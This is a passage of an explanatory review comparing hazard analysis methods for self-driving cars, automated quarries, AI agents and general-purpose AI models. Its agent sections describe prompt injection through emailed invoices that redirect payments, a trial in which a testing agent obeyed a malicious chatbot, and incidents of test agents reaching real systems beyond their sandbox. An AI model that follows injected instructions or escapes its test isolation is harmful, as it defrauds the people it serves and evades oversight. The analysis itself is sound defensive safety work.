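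Moving reflective strips on the arms and legs help human drivers recognise a walking person. But the strips "probably confounded" the cars' sensors, David Kidd, the study's author, told Safety + Health Magazine. This explanation is an inference from how the cars behaved. An analyst who considered only human drivers would naturally assume that someone in reflective clothing is easy to detect. Road workers wear such clothing, so this mistake would affect some of the people most exposed to traffic.

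### Hazards first, then causes

A supporter of capability analysis can reply that it was never meant to find every cause. An engineer can use it to work out how soon the car must detect a pedestrian and how dangerous it is if the car doesn't. A specialist in cameras or radar can then work out why detection might fail. On this view, glare and reflective strips are causes of a hazard already in the capability analysis. The worked example supports this, because its deviations and consequences stayed the same across sensors.

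The approach could also save work. Molloy and McDermid compare it with civil aviation, where engineers keep lists of known hazards for standard capabilities and extend them for new designs. Many large airliners have landing gear with wheels that swivel freely, but the Airbus A380 has steerable ones, which adds the hazard of landing with the wheels pointing the wrong way. Carmakers could similarly share a list of hazards for lane keeping or cruise control and add to it for each implementation.

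The A380 also shows the limits of the reply, because its steerable wheels introduced a new way for a landing to go wrong. Engineers would have had to revise the hazard list as well as look for causes. Even when technology adds no hazards, engineers can't use a capability analysis alone to decide which hazards deserve the most attention. They also need to know how often the camera misses people and which people it misses.

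Starting from the technology has its own difficulties. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, start from five limitations of the neural networks that cars use for perception, and derive a hazard and a safety goal from each:

- **Generalisation.** The network misses objects in conditions unlike its training data.
- **Efficiency.** It needs so much computation that its results may arrive too late for the car to brake.
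- **Explainability.** Engineers can't properly check or debug it, so some of its faults remain hidden.
- **Plausibility.** It reports things that make no physical sense, such as pedestrians floating in mid-air.
- **Robustness.** Small changes to its input can cause large errors. For example, an attacker might put a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network classify it as empty road.

Four of these lead to deviations that an analyst could have found with the guidewords "no", "late", "as well as" and "other than". Their safety goals are also quite general, such as delivering perception results in time to avoid danger. This suggests that the two starting points complement each other. An analyst can derive a requirement for timely detection from the capabilities, then examine the network to learn that heavy computation could prevent it.

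Explainability fits no guideword because guidewords describe errors in the output, while explainability affects whether engineers can find those errors. Deliberate attacks also need separate treatment, since an analyst who writes "vehicle not detected" has no particular reason to consider that an attacker could cause this with a sticker. Pavlitska and colleagues therefore combine the car industry's hazard analysis with its threat analysis, which examines what an attacker could do. They also report that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions neural networks, and that newer standards cover the five limitations only in part. Their evaluation applies the procedure on paper to broad limitations, so it doesn't show that the combined method finds more than the separate ones.

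*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) applies the hazard analysis from ISO 26262 to SimLingo, a newer driving system that uses a vision-language-action model, a learned model that turns images and text into actions. The analysts work from the system's functions and also consider dangerous instructions, a new kind of input for a driving system. They can do both without looking inside the model.

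Molloy and McDermid's method examines the information passed from understanding to deciding, so it is harder to use on a system where a single learned model does both. Such a model may have no explicit list of objects and lane markings for engineers to inspect. A function-level analysis can therefore still be used after a change of technology that makes a more detailed one difficult, but it would have the same gaps as before, and engineers would have one fewer place to look for causes.

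The detailed analysis also depends on how well the analysts know the finished system. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* warns that a SHARD analysis can lose much of its value if the implementation differs significantly from the design or from what the analysts understood. A technology-specific HAZOP could become outdated as soon as the manufacturer updates the cars' perception software.

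### The York framework

McDermid and colleagues connect the general and the technology-specific levels in a framework with five processes:

- **SACE** covers the whole autonomous system and its surroundings.
- **SAUS**, safety assurance of understanding in autonomous systems, looks for errors in the world model. It includes the perception HAZOP.
- **SADA**, safety assurance of decision-making in autonomous systems, looks for decisions that would be undesirable even with a perfect world model. It includes the decision analysis that Osborne and colleagues tried on delivery robots.
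- **AMLAS**, assurance of machine learning for use in autonomous systems, covers each learned component.
- **SOCA**, social acceptability of autonomous systems, covers ethical questions such as fairness and who bears the risks.

Requirements connect the first four. For the lane keeping car, engineers could use SACE to require that it stay in its lane on bends. With SAUS, they would turn this into a requirement to estimate the radius 140 metres ahead. With AMLAS, they would set a performance requirement for the learned component, collect training images that include low sun and worn paint, and test the trained model on separate images. They would then check that it still performs well on the car's computer. AMLAS needs safety requirements to start from, and Molloy and McDermid wanted to provide a method for deriving them for perception because they knew of no existing one.

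Findings about the technology also have to inform higher-level decisions. If tests show that the camera can't meet the requirement in low sun, engineers may have to lower the car's speed or exclude those conditions from its operational domain. McDermid and colleagues allow for this by having engineers repeat the stages of SACE as the design develops.

McDermid and colleagues argue that autonomy "does not subvert existing safety processes", which engineers should supplement with methods for perception, decisions and machine learning. Engineers still have to look for single points of failure, for example, and can still analyse an ordinary brake or power supply with FMEA. This position is sensible and fits the lane keeping example, where an old method needed a few new guidewords and a lot of specialist knowledge. But McDermid and colleagues also say that autonomous systems and machine learning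 require engineers to reconsider the long-established model in which a fault produces an error and an error produces a failure. Much of conventional safety analysis relies on that model, so the necessary changes may be larger than "supplement" suggests.

Evidence for the framework is uneven. Engineers have used AMLAS on satellite software that detects wildfires and on decision support in healthcare, and a separate group used it on emergency braking for pedestrians. McDermid and colleagues report less experience with SACE, and say their approach does not specify precisely how much evidence a safety case needs. For the perception HAZOP, Molloy and McDermid describe only the partial road-vehicle analysis and an early trial, still under way in 2022, on a small delivery robot in a university building.

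## Capabilities shared between people and machines

A lane keeping system can steer a car along a motorway, but if a mattress falls off the truck ahead, the driver may have to notice it and steer around it. The driver and the system therefore avoid collisions together. In an automated quarry, several machines load, carry and crush rock, and none of them could do the whole job alone. An analyst who examines each person or machine separately can easily miss hazards that come from how they divide the work.

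### Who does what in a partly automated car

*Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) presents a hazard analysis for cars that share control with a driver. The controllability ratings in ISO 26262 assume the driver is always in control, and Monkhouse wanted a method that still worked when this was only partly true.

One vehicle model divides driving into three levels. At the strategic level, the driver or the car chooses a route and judges whether the conditions suit automation, which takes several seconds or longer. At the manoeuvring level, decisions about actions such as following or overtaking another vehicle take a second or two. At the control level, small steering and braking corrections take milliseconds.

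At each level, the driver or software makes decisions using a model of the surroundings and compares that model with new information from the senses or sensors. If the two differ greatly, a higher level handles the problem, as when a driver who has been steering without thinking feels the car slide. The driver's model can also differ from the car's. When another vehicle cuts in, an alert driver often anticipates it and reacts early, while adaptive cruise control may not brake until the vehicle is well into the lane.

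Monkhouse describes driving with a list of "behavioural competencies", such as "avoid obstacles" and "navigate junctions", which are close to what other authors call capabilities. Pfab and colleagues worded their graph of driving abilities to suit any driver, but Monkhouse specifies which driver is responsible. For each competency, the analyst records who performs it, who monitors it and who keeps the vehicle safe. Each role can belong to the human, the automation or both.

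### Highway assist

One of her case studies is Alfa Romeo's Highway Assist System, which controls a car's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and its position in the lane. The driver keeps a light grip on the steering wheel and remains responsible for safety.

| Competency | Level | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain speed, maintain position in lane, follow other vehicles | Manoeuvring | The system |
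| Avoid obstacles, decide right of way | Manoeuvring | Mostly the driver |
| Respond to traffic conditions, watch the surroundings | Strategic | The driver |

The analyst then applies STPA's guidewords to the commands that the driver and system share. The full case study has 12 competencies and nine commands, but only two of the commands are shared: where to steer and how hard to accelerate or brake. In a simplified version of the case study, applying the guidewords to these two commands identified 18 unsafe control actions.

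Some of the 18 would appear in any STPA, such as steering too little to stay in the lane. Others come from considering two competencies together. For example, "maintain position in lane" may push the car towards the centre of the lane while "avoid obstacles" requires it to leave. The driver tries to steer around the mattress while the system steers back towards it. Both are behaving as intended, and the hazard arises only because they control the steering at the same time.

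To find causes, Monkhouse adds questions about what the driver and the system each understand and how long they need to respond. One possible cause is that the driver sees an object far ahead, feels the wheel move and wrongly assumes the system is avoiding the object. Another is that the driver knocks the wheel by accident, and the system treats this as a request to switch off. She therefore suggests that engineers specify how hard and for how long a driver must steer to cancel the system, and make it obvious whether the system is on. The steering threshold is a compromise, since a low one allows accidental cancellations and a high one makes the driver fight the system in an emergency.

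The questions about time matter most when the system asks the driver to take over. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second when the vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals a stationary car 100 metres away. Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes

$$\frac{30^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 64 \text{ metres}$$

which leaves 36 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the driver to understand the situation and brake. A driver who needs 2 seconds hits the stationary car at about 41 mph. Monkhouse points out that drivers may be startled if they have never had such a request before, and that inattentive drivers may need time to decide whether to brake or change lane.

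The responsibility table can't show this problem by itself. Monkhouse uses "responsibility" only for an assigned duty, so the table can list the driver as responsible for avoiding obstacles even when the driver has no time to do it. The operator in Tempe also had a duty to watch the road. An analyst who uses only the table could therefore think that someone has a capability when nobody does.

### A proof of concept

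Monkhouse considers her method a proof of concept that needs further testing in product development. She compared her highway assist analysis with an earlier STPA of lane centring by Becker and colleagues. Theirs had more than 20 commands, which is over twice her nine, although she describes it as about 60% more. A shorter analysis saves time but is an improvement only if it finds the important hazards.

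The comparison between Monkhouse's analysis and that of Becker and colleagues was inconclusive. Becker's team had excluded hazards that occur without a malfunction, and they examined a single function instead of a complete product. Monkhouse found that they had missed the loss of vehicle stability, which she calls a critical omission. However, her own model can't explicitly show how the steering, brakes and differential coordinate to turn the car. She also says it is impossible to tell how much of her success came from the method rather than from her 25 years in the industry.

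Monkhouse also held a workshop with engineers from Oxbotica, a developer of self-driving systems. They liked the three levels and thought the responsibility table would be useful for describing a system. But when they each filled in the table for their own vehicle system, their answers differed. Monkhouse couldn't tell whether the method was unreliable or the engineers knew different things about the system. The disagreement is a problem for a method that builds on the table. The workshop was too short for the engineers to try the hazard analysis itself.

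### When the machine gives advice

In some teams the machine only recommends an action, and the person decides whether to follow it. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a five-step method for such teams:

1. Draw an activity diagram with separate lanes for the person and the machine.
2. Mark every arrow that crosses between the lanes as a point of interaction.
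3. Apply a generic list of failure modes to each point.
4. Reword the relevant failure modes for the application.
5. Trace the causes and effects of each one through the diagram.

The paper's example is an invented AI system that helps an air traffic controller decide the order in which aircraft land. It was inspired by an incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft earlier after it had declared a fuel emergency. The generic questions in the table below come from the paper, but most of the examples were added here as illustrations.

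| Failure mode | Question about the machine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is its output acceptable? | It often recommends landings too close together |
| Bias | Do its unacceptable outputs follow a pattern? | It repeatedly delays small aircraft |
| Variability | Does the same input give the same output? | Two identical requests give different sequences |
| Stability | Can a small change in input greatly change the output? | The recommended sequence keeps changing |
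| Uncertainty | Does it handle and report confidence properly? | It presents a guess as a firm recommendation |
| Robustness | Does it degrade gracefully near the limits of its domain? | Its advice becomes useless in an unusual emergency |

A second list covers the person, who may use the output as intended, misuse it, abuse it or stop using it. For example, a controller who can't understand a recommendation in time may follow it blindly or learn to ignore the system.

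These lists add to HAZOP by including bias, variability and stability, which describe patterns across many outputs. HAZOP guidewords such as "late" and "other than" usually describe a single wrong output. For example, a controller could receive ten landing sequences in a minute and be unable to use any of them, even though each one is reasonable.

The six questions about the machine do not cover the failure that Larwood and colleagues trace in most detail, in which the controller can't understand a recommendation in time. They say the list is not exhaustive, and they would like others to extend it. They also offer no fixed procedure for the fifth step, where an analyst works out whether a failure leads to a delay or a crash. Their published table gives failure modes for only one of its four interactions, so the example illustrates the method but does not test it.

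### An automated quarry

Researchers at Mälardalen University in Sweden have applied several methods to an automated quarry based on a Volvo Construction Equipment research project. An excavator feeds rock into a mobile crusher. The crusher or a wheel loader then fills driverless haulers, which carry the rock to a second, fixed crusher. A central system gives the haulers their missions and is meant to keep them apart.

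In *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA*, Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat divided the quarry into eight systems and adapted HAZOP's guidewords to the messages between them. For example, "more" can mean that a message reaches too many machines, and "reverse" means that the sender and receiver are swapped.

One hazard, found with the guideword "late", is that a hauler receives the wheel loader's position too late and doesn't keep a safe distance. If the loader moves at 3 metres per second and the message is 2 seconds late, the position is wrong by 6 metres. This can happen even if the hauler's brakes and the loader's position sensor work perfectly. Another hazard, found with "other than", is that a mission goes to the wrong hauler, which may then drive into an area where people are working.

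The suggested remedies are less convincing. One listed cause of the misdirected mission is a person giving the wrong command, but the recommendation is to use an efficient networking protocol, which would not prevent that mistake.

Ul Muram and colleagues then used the HAZOP results to build fault trees for human injury and other accidents. They conclude that these accidents come from either communication failures or failures in the machines' subsystems. This conclusion was nearly inevitable, because the trees consist mostly of failures the HAZOP had already found. The trees have no obvious branch for an accident in which every machine follows its instructions but the instructions are incompatible.

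### A hauler with no controller

Such an accident could happen when a worker takes a hauler out of the fleet, perhaps for maintenance, and drives it by remote control. In *How to Analyze the Safety of Concepts for a System-of-Systems?*, Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat examine two designs for this handover. They use part of SafeSoS, a process that describes a site at three levels of detail. At the middle level, engineers model the messages between machines but not the machines' internal parts.

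In the first design, the remote control asks the fleet control system to release the hauler, and then connects to it. In the second, the remote control asks the hauler, which asks the fleet control system to release it. Both designs can leave the hauler with no controller for a time:

| Stage of the handover | Who controls the hauler | Which emergency button stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Fleet control system | The one in the control room |
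| Released but not yet connected | Nobody | Possibly neither |
| Connected | Worker with the remote control | The one on the remote control |

This hazard arises from the interaction of the hauler, the fleet control system and the remote control. Even if each has a working emergency stop, there can be a gap during which the hauler has no controller. If the remote control connects too early, the hauler instead has two controllers, like the car whose driver and lane keeping system steer in different directions.

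Baumgart and colleagues describe the gap before they apply any guidewords, so they probably found it mainly through their knowledge of the site and the diagram of the messages. They then convert the diagram into a table and analyse it with a mixture of FMEA and HAZOP. Using the guideword "other than", they find that a corrupted identification number could connect the remote control to the wrong hauler, which might then move towards someone repairing it. The table also helps them compare the designs. The second design needs fewer messages, but a faulty hauler could send an unwanted request to leave the fleet.

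The researchers left out the site operator, who can also change a hauler's status, to keep the diagrams small. They acknowledge that this operator may complicate the handover, so a complete analysis would have to include a third possible controller. They also say their method has difficulty finding failures that spread through several machines.

In a companion to Hawkins's guidance for cars, Baumgart and Punnekkat report that using STPA revealed a version of the same gap, in which an unintended release command could leave a hauler moving with no controller. But they argue that STPA can't identify hazards that arise only from a combination of commands, because the analyst examines one command at a time. This is true of the basic procedure, though analysts can extend it, as Monkhouse's pairs of competencies show.

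### Describing a hazard with an ontology

In *Hazard Analysis on a System of Systems using the Hazard Ontology*, Adach, Ali and colleagues use a formal scheme of 11 concepts and 14 relationships. The concepts include the objects involved, the roles they play, the initiating event and the victim. In one scenario, an operator tries to update a wheel loader, which malfunctions and sends outdated data to the other machines. A dump truck then collides with the loader.

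The scheme requires the analyst to state which machine depends on which, which is useful when damage done by one machine originates in another. It treats the collision as the hazard and the damaged loader as the accident. By the usual definition, the hazard would come earlier, when the truck is relying on outdated data.

Adach and colleagues conclude that the ontology helps identify hazards that they might otherwise have missed. Their three scenarios are weak evidence for this, because each is a complete story that they sort into the ontology's categories. Someone still had to think of the failed update in one scenario. In another, a truck fails to detect a person in bad weather, which an ordinary analysis of the truck's perception would also cover.

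### Larger sites and teams

All of these methods become harder to use as the number of participants grows. The first handover design sends five messages between machines. With the nine groups of guidewords that Ul Muram and colleagues use, an analyst has 45 combinations to consider, which is manageable. But up to eight haulers can work in the quarry at once, and two handovers may overlap. If each handover keeps its own messages in order, the two sets can still mix in

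$$\frac{10!}{5! \times 5!} = 252$$

ways, and three handovers can mix in 756,756. Most of these orders are probably harmless, but nobody could check them all by hand.

Baumgart and Punnekkat suggest using Petri nets, which are mathematical models of a system's possible states and the events that change them. Engineers can use them to look for cases where machines have conflicting records of who is in control, or wait for each other forever. This could help engineers handle the number of combinations, but it won't reveal a problem involving a site operator they left out of the model. Adach and colleagues report that the ontology already produces a vast amount of data, and they are developing software to handle it.

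Monkhouse manages complexity by focusing on the commands that people and machines share. This works well for one driver in one car, but she says the method needs to expand to cover several vehicles. The quarry researchers had some advantages here because their site has a central control system and a known list of machines. On a public road, cars from different manufacturers have no common controller, and pedestrians don't send their positions to anyone.

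People can also run out of time when they share a capability with many machines. Suppose that a remote operator supervises eight vehicles, each of which independently needs help 5% of the time. At least two need help at once about 6% of the time, and with 20 vehicles this rises to 26%. A separate responsibility table for each vehicle would correctly name the operator as the person who keeps it safe, but none would show that the operator sometimes has to help more than one vehicle at once.

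## AI agents analysed by what they can do

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. A company might use one to read email, run code or pay suppliers. An agent can cause harm without a physical body, for example by leaking personal data, deleting a database or sending money to the wrong account. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) proposes the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework, a method for finding and controlling such risks. The framework is meant for central teams that oversee many different agents. Khoo and Foo work for GovTech, which develops digital services for Singapore's government.

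### Capabilities instead of tools

A description of an agent that lists its model and tools soon becomes outdated. A company may replace the model within months, and Khoo and colleagues name four search services that do much the same job. A single tool can also allow many different actions. GitHub's connector, for example, lets an agent both read proposed changes to software and make changes itself. Separate rules for every tool would be inconsistent and soon out of date.

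Khoo and colleagues therefore start from capabilities, which they define as the actions an agent can carry out by itself with the tools and resources it has. A link to a bank's payment system is a tool, and paying an invoice is a capability. They also expect that organisations will be able to apply stricter controls to agents that can do more, and that people without technical training will find it easier to think about actions than about software.

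Some of the framework's controls still depend on current technology. Six of the 88 apply only to servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. If developers move to another standard, the capability "search the web" will stay the same, but those six controls will need rewriting.

### From a capability to a control

Khoo and colleagues look for risks in an agent's components, design and capabilities. The components are the model, its tools, its instructions and its memory. The design covers how agents work together, what each has permission to do, and how people monitor them. Every agent has components and a design, so the 18 risks listed under those two categories always apply. An earlier version of the project's website, GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, calls these "baseline" risks. Another 28 risks depend on which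 of 13 capabilities the agent has.

| Group | Capability | What the agent can do | Risks listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Planning and goal management | Turn a broad instruction into steps | 2 |
| Cognitive | Agent delegation | Give subtasks to other agents | 2 |
| Cognitive | Tool use | Choose the best tool for a task | 1 |
| Interaction | Natural language communication | Converse with people | 0 |
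| Interaction | Multimodal understanding and generation | Take in or produce images, sound or video | 6 |
| Interaction | Official communication | Publish statements for an organisation without human oversight | 2 |
| Interaction | Business transactions | Pay, book or order | 2 |
| Interaction | Internet and search access | Look things up online | 2 |
| Interaction | Computer use | Operate a mouse and keyboard | 2 |
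| Interaction | Other programmatic interfaces | Exchange data directly with other software | 1 |
| Operational | Code execution | Write and run programs | 2 |
| Operational | File and data management | Read, change or delete files and databases | 4 |
| Operational | System management | Change settings and manage computing resources | 2 |

The zero for natural language communication is surprising, since false or hateful text is a well-known problem with language models. The register puts these risks under multimodal generation, so an analyst who ticks only "natural language communication" for a simple chatbot would miss them.

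Each entry in the register combines a source of risk with a failure mode and a hazard. There are three failure modes: the agent performs badly, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. For example, when an agent overwhelms a database with inefficient queries, the source of risk is file and data management, the failure mode is the agent's poor performance, and the hazard is a disrupted application. Khoo and colleagues use "hazard" for the resulting impact, such as a data breach or inappropriate content. By the usual definition these are mostly harms, and the hazard comes earlier, for instance when an agent with access to confidential files starts following an outsider's instructions.

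The organisation then rates the impact and likelihood of each risk from 1 to 5 and sets a threshold for each rating. A risk that reaches both thresholds is "relevant" and needs controls. Organisations must adopt "cardinal" controls as written and can adapt "standard" ones, while "best practice" controls are for high-risk systems.

Khoo and colleagues illustrate the process with two invented agents. Researcher, which searches the web and writes reports, has 38 applicable risks, of which 10 are relevant and lead to 17 controls. Vibe Coder, which builds web apps for people who can't program, has 48 applicable risks, of which 25 are relevant.

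These figures don't match the published register, which contains only 46 risks. Two of Researcher's ten relevant risks have numbers that aren't in the register. The paper's detailed assessment marks nine risks as relevant, but only three of them are among the ten. The examples probably use a different version of the register. The mistake is clerical, but it matters because the method uses risk numbers to look up controls.

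### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company wants an agent to read invoices that suppliers email as text files, run code to check the totals, and pay the suppliers. The agent has seven capabilities: planning, tool use, natural language communication, business transactions, other programmatic interfaces (for the email and banking systems), code execution, and file and data management. The register lists 12 risks for these capabilities, and the baseline risks bring the total to 30.

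The result depends on how the analyst classifies email. Invoices from outsiders could contain hidden instructions that the model mistakes for its user's, an attack known as prompt injection. The register lists this attack under file and data management, internet access and computer use. But if the analyst treats email only as a programmatic interface, the one listed risk is that the agent uses an unfamiliar interface incorrectly. A careful analyst might still notice the attack, because the baseline risks include unsanitised inputs.

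The table covers five of the 30 risks. The ratings are illustrative. The thresholds, 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, are the ones Khoo and colleagues use for Researcher.

| Capability | Risk | Impact | Likelihood | Relevant | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File and data management | An invoice contains hidden instructions | 5 | 4 | Yes | Scan outside files for threats, filter inputs for injected instructions |
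| Code execution | The agent runs vulnerable or malicious code | 4 | 4 | Yes | Isolate the code and block its network access, review it before it runs |
| Planning | The plan ignores a user's requirement, such as holding back a disputed invoice | 3 | 4 | Yes | Require human approval for high-impact actions, test planning regularly |
| Business transactions | The agent makes a payment above its authorised limit | 5 | 3 | No | None required |
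| Other programmatic interfaces | The agent misuses the bank's interface | 4 | 2 | No | None required |

The unauthorised payment is excluded even though its impact times its likelihood is 15, compared with 12 for the planning risk. Two separate thresholds can exclude a severe risk because it is only moderately likely. With a likelihood threshold of 3, which Khoo and colleagues use for Vibe Coder, the company would keep this risk. It would then have to consider controls such as asking the user to confirm every transaction, or letting the agent only propose payments that a separate program carries out. In this example, the planning risk happens to require human approval already.

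The table also misses a danger that involves several capabilities. A hidden instruction could tell the agent that a supplier has changed its bank account. The payment would be for the right amount, in the right name and within the agent's limit, so a busy manager might well approve it. The agent's seven capabilities form 21 pairs, not counting larger combinations. Khoo and colleagues recognise that capabilities can combine to create risks, but they leave such combinations to the organisation's assessment of "residual" risk, the risk that remains after it has applied the controls.

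### ARCvisor

*ARCvisor* (Foo, Khoo and Lee) presents a web tool that automates much of this work. The user fills in a form about the agent or provides a link to its code. A language model writes a description of the agent and selects its capabilities from the ARC list. The tool looks up the corresponding risks, and another model rates the impact and likelihood of each and explains its ratings. The user checks and corrects the results at each stage, sets the thresholds, and records which of the recommended controls the organisation has implemented or planned. The tool can export a report for auditors.

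The tool stores the register in machine-readable files, so when a central team adds a risk, every later assessment includes it. This is an advantage over spreadsheets that each department maintains separately.

Foo and colleagues tested the tool in a small pilot with their organisation's governance and engineering staff, who used it on real agents that the organisation was considering. On average, participants rated its usability 4.8 out of 5 and its accuracy 4.4. All said it cut assessment time by more than half.

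The pilot gives stronger evidence that staff like the tool than that it finds the important risks. Foo and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small but don't give the number of participants. They asked whether ARCvisor had identified all the "intuitively obvious" risks, a question that can't reveal any less obvious ones it missed. One participant noticed that it had overlooked a capability, and missing a capability leaves out all the risks listed for it. For the invoice agent, omitting file and data management would remove four risks, including the hidden instructions.

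### Singapore's framework for agentic AI

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) also wrote broader guidance for organisations that use agents. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) introduced the guidance in January with *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA updated it in May and June after feedback from more than 60 companies.

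IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) cites ARC as one of the sources for its diagram of an agent's components, recommends it for a fuller list of technical controls, and includes it in the further reading. The guidance doesn't require organisations to use ARC's capability list or risk register.

IMDA instead describes an agent by its "action-space" (the actions its tools and permissions allow) and its autonomy (how much it decides for itself how to act). The action-space is close to what Khoo and colleagues call capabilities. Treating autonomy separately is useful because two agents with the same capabilities can pose different risks. An agent that pays invoices only after a person approves each one is usually safer than one that pays them without approval.

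IMDA also lists factors that affect impact and likelihood, such as whether an action is reversible, and these would help an organisation choose its ratings. In one of its case studies, the company Dayos uses an agent for internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request for severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically check the agent's work. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30% it proposes a solution that an engineer must approve, and it does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

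The guidance warns that people tend to trust automated systems too much. It suggests tracking how often human reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, because a low rate may mean they approve everything without thinking. The same measure would suit ARCvisor, whose users have to check a language model's suggestions. However, Foo and colleagues do not report how often the pilot's participants changed these suggestions.

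### Looking up risks and deriving them

An important limitation of ARC as a form of hazard analysis is that developers look risks up in a register, so it covers only risks that somebody has already thought of. Like civil aviation's lists of known hazards, the register works well for familiar problems and saves each team from rediscovering them.

Khoo and colleagues do provide a way to extend the register. The seven types of component and design element, together with the 13 capabilities, give 20 sources of risk. With three failure modes and nine categories of hazard, there are

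$$20 \times 3 \times 9 = 540$$

combinations, which a team can use as prompts, much as a HAZOP team uses guidewords. Combining "business transactions" with "tool malfunction", for example, suggests that the bank's system might report an error after a payment has gone through, and the agent might then pay again. The register has no entry for this.

However, they suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support. This keeps the register to a manageable length and excludes far-fetched entries, but it could also exclude a new hazard until somebody has published a study of it or suffered the harm. Double payments would probably pass this test because they are a familiar problem in ordinary software, but a hazard specific to a new kind of agent might not.

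IMDA recommends threat modelling, in which analysts work out how an attacker could compromise a particular system. One technique, taint tracing, follows untrusted data through the system. For the invoice agent, an analyst would follow the account number from the supplier's email to the payment. This leads to the requirement that the agent take account numbers only from the company's own records. The closest control in ARC's register is fraud detection, which is only "best practice". Khoo and colleagues consider threat modelling too complex for many developers, especially those without training in cybersecurity. This is a fair reason to offer a simpler method for routine agents, but a weaker one for an agent with access to a bank account.

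A joint trial by Google and Singaporean agencies, described in IMDA's guidance, also shows the value of analysing a specific task. The agent's job was to test the safety of other organisations' chatbots. The testers realised that an attacker could create a chatbot whose replies contained harmful instructions, so they tried this attack. In some cases the agent followed the instructions and opened arbitrary web addresses. ARC's register includes prompt injection through computer use, but an analyst would need to consider this agent's job to think of a malicious chatbot.

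In several incidents in 2026, AI agents under test reached real computer systems outside the test. An inventory of intended capabilities would probably not have listed this hazard clearly. A developer who believed the test had no internet connection would have no reason to tick "internet and search access". The two risks listed under that entry are malicious websites and unreliable information, which concern the internet's effects on the agent rather than harm the agent could do to others.

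The closest entry is a baseline risk, "unauthorised privilege escalation", which covers agents that gain extra permissions through faulty settings or by exploiting a weakness. A careful team could have recognised the danger from this entry, but it would also have had to rate the risk. In the Researcher example, Khoo and colleagues rate it 1 for both impact and likelihood because the agent has no restricted resources. A team that trusted its test environment might reason the same way and discard the risk.

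Under Khoo and colleagues' definition, an accidental route to the internet gives an agent new capabilities. But their procedure relies on developers to declare capabilities, and developers can declare only the ones they know about. A HAZOP team that applied the guide word "more" to the agent's network access would at least have to ask what the agent could reach if the isolation failed. IMDA comes close to this question when it advises organisations to weigh the benefits of realistic tests against the risk of giving agents early access to tools that affect the real world. What the agent could reach depends partly on how good the model is at finding weaknesses in software. ARC's register has an entry for a model with too little ability but none for a model with more ability than its developers expected.

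## General-purpose AI models and lists of dangerous capabilities

An analyst can follow the work of an invoice-paying agent from the supplier's email to the bank, but the language model inside the agent has no fixed task. The same model might mark homework for one customer and look for weaknesses in a computer network for another, and its developer can't list every use in advance. An analyst studying the model therefore has no set task to divide into smaller activities, as the Braunschweig engineers did for their truck, and no building to survey.

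*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025), from the US nonprofit Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, proposes a method for general-purpose AI models. Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance that a sequence of events will damage a reactor's core, often by combining the known failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, so Wisakanto and colleagues start from what they call "aspects" of the system.

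### From four aspects to single hazards

They sort aspects into four categories:

- **Capabilities** are what the system can do, such as plan or reason, including abilities that nobody intended.
- **Domain knowledge** is what it knows about risky subjects, such as cybersecurity or biology.
- **Affordances** are what its setting lets it do, such as the tools and permissions it has.
- **Impact domains** are where harm ends up: individuals, society or the natural world.

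In their capability-based framework for AI agents, Khoo and colleagues count an action as a capability only if the agent has the tools for it. For a general-purpose model, it is more useful to separate ability from access to tools, because the developer determines the model's abilities during training, while each customer can change which tools it has.

The four categories are the top level of a taxonomy with five levels. Below them are 10 groups and then 61 aspects, more than half of them capabilities. The table follows one branch to the bottom, using an example from the paper. (The paper doesn't name the aspect in this example, but social sciences is the obvious one.)

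| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Category | Domain knowledge |
| Group | High-risk knowledge domain |
| Aspect | Social sciences |
| Hazard cluster | Psychology and cognitive science |
| Hazard | Fraudulent messages tailored to one person |

Wisakanto and colleagues intend the top three levels to be comprehensive, but not the bottom two. Assessors fill in the bottom two for their own system using incident databases, experts and catalogues of known attacks, so they still do much of the work of identifying individual hazards. The method comes with a spreadsheet workbook, but the project's website, PRA for AI, lists both lower levels among the workbook's upcoming features.

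Bottleneck analysis is one of three techniques that help with this. The assessor imagines one aspect at the highest level plausible for the system and holds everything else fixed. For an agent in a sealed test environment, the assessor might consider what the agent could do with the widest access to tools it might plausibly get. This helps only if the team accepts that the isolation might fail, as it did in several incidents in 2026.

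The second technique separates hazards of incompetence, the familiar cases in which a system fails at something useful, from hazards of competence, in which it succeeds at something nobody wanted. The office robot pushing open a fire door is an example of the second kind, because the robot performs the action correctly. Guidewords such as "omitted" and "late" are poor at finding hazards of competence because they describe a capability going wrong.

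Thirdly, the assessor looks for aspects that are dangerous together. The 61 aspects form 1,830 pairs, which is too many for most teams to rate. For standard assessments, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend rating the 45 pairs formed by the 10 groups instead. Larger combinations can matter too. Their example is good reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer system, which together could allow attacks that no two of them would. There are 35,990 possible sets of three aspects, and for these they advise assessors to rely on threats that somebody has already thought of.

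### A biased triage model

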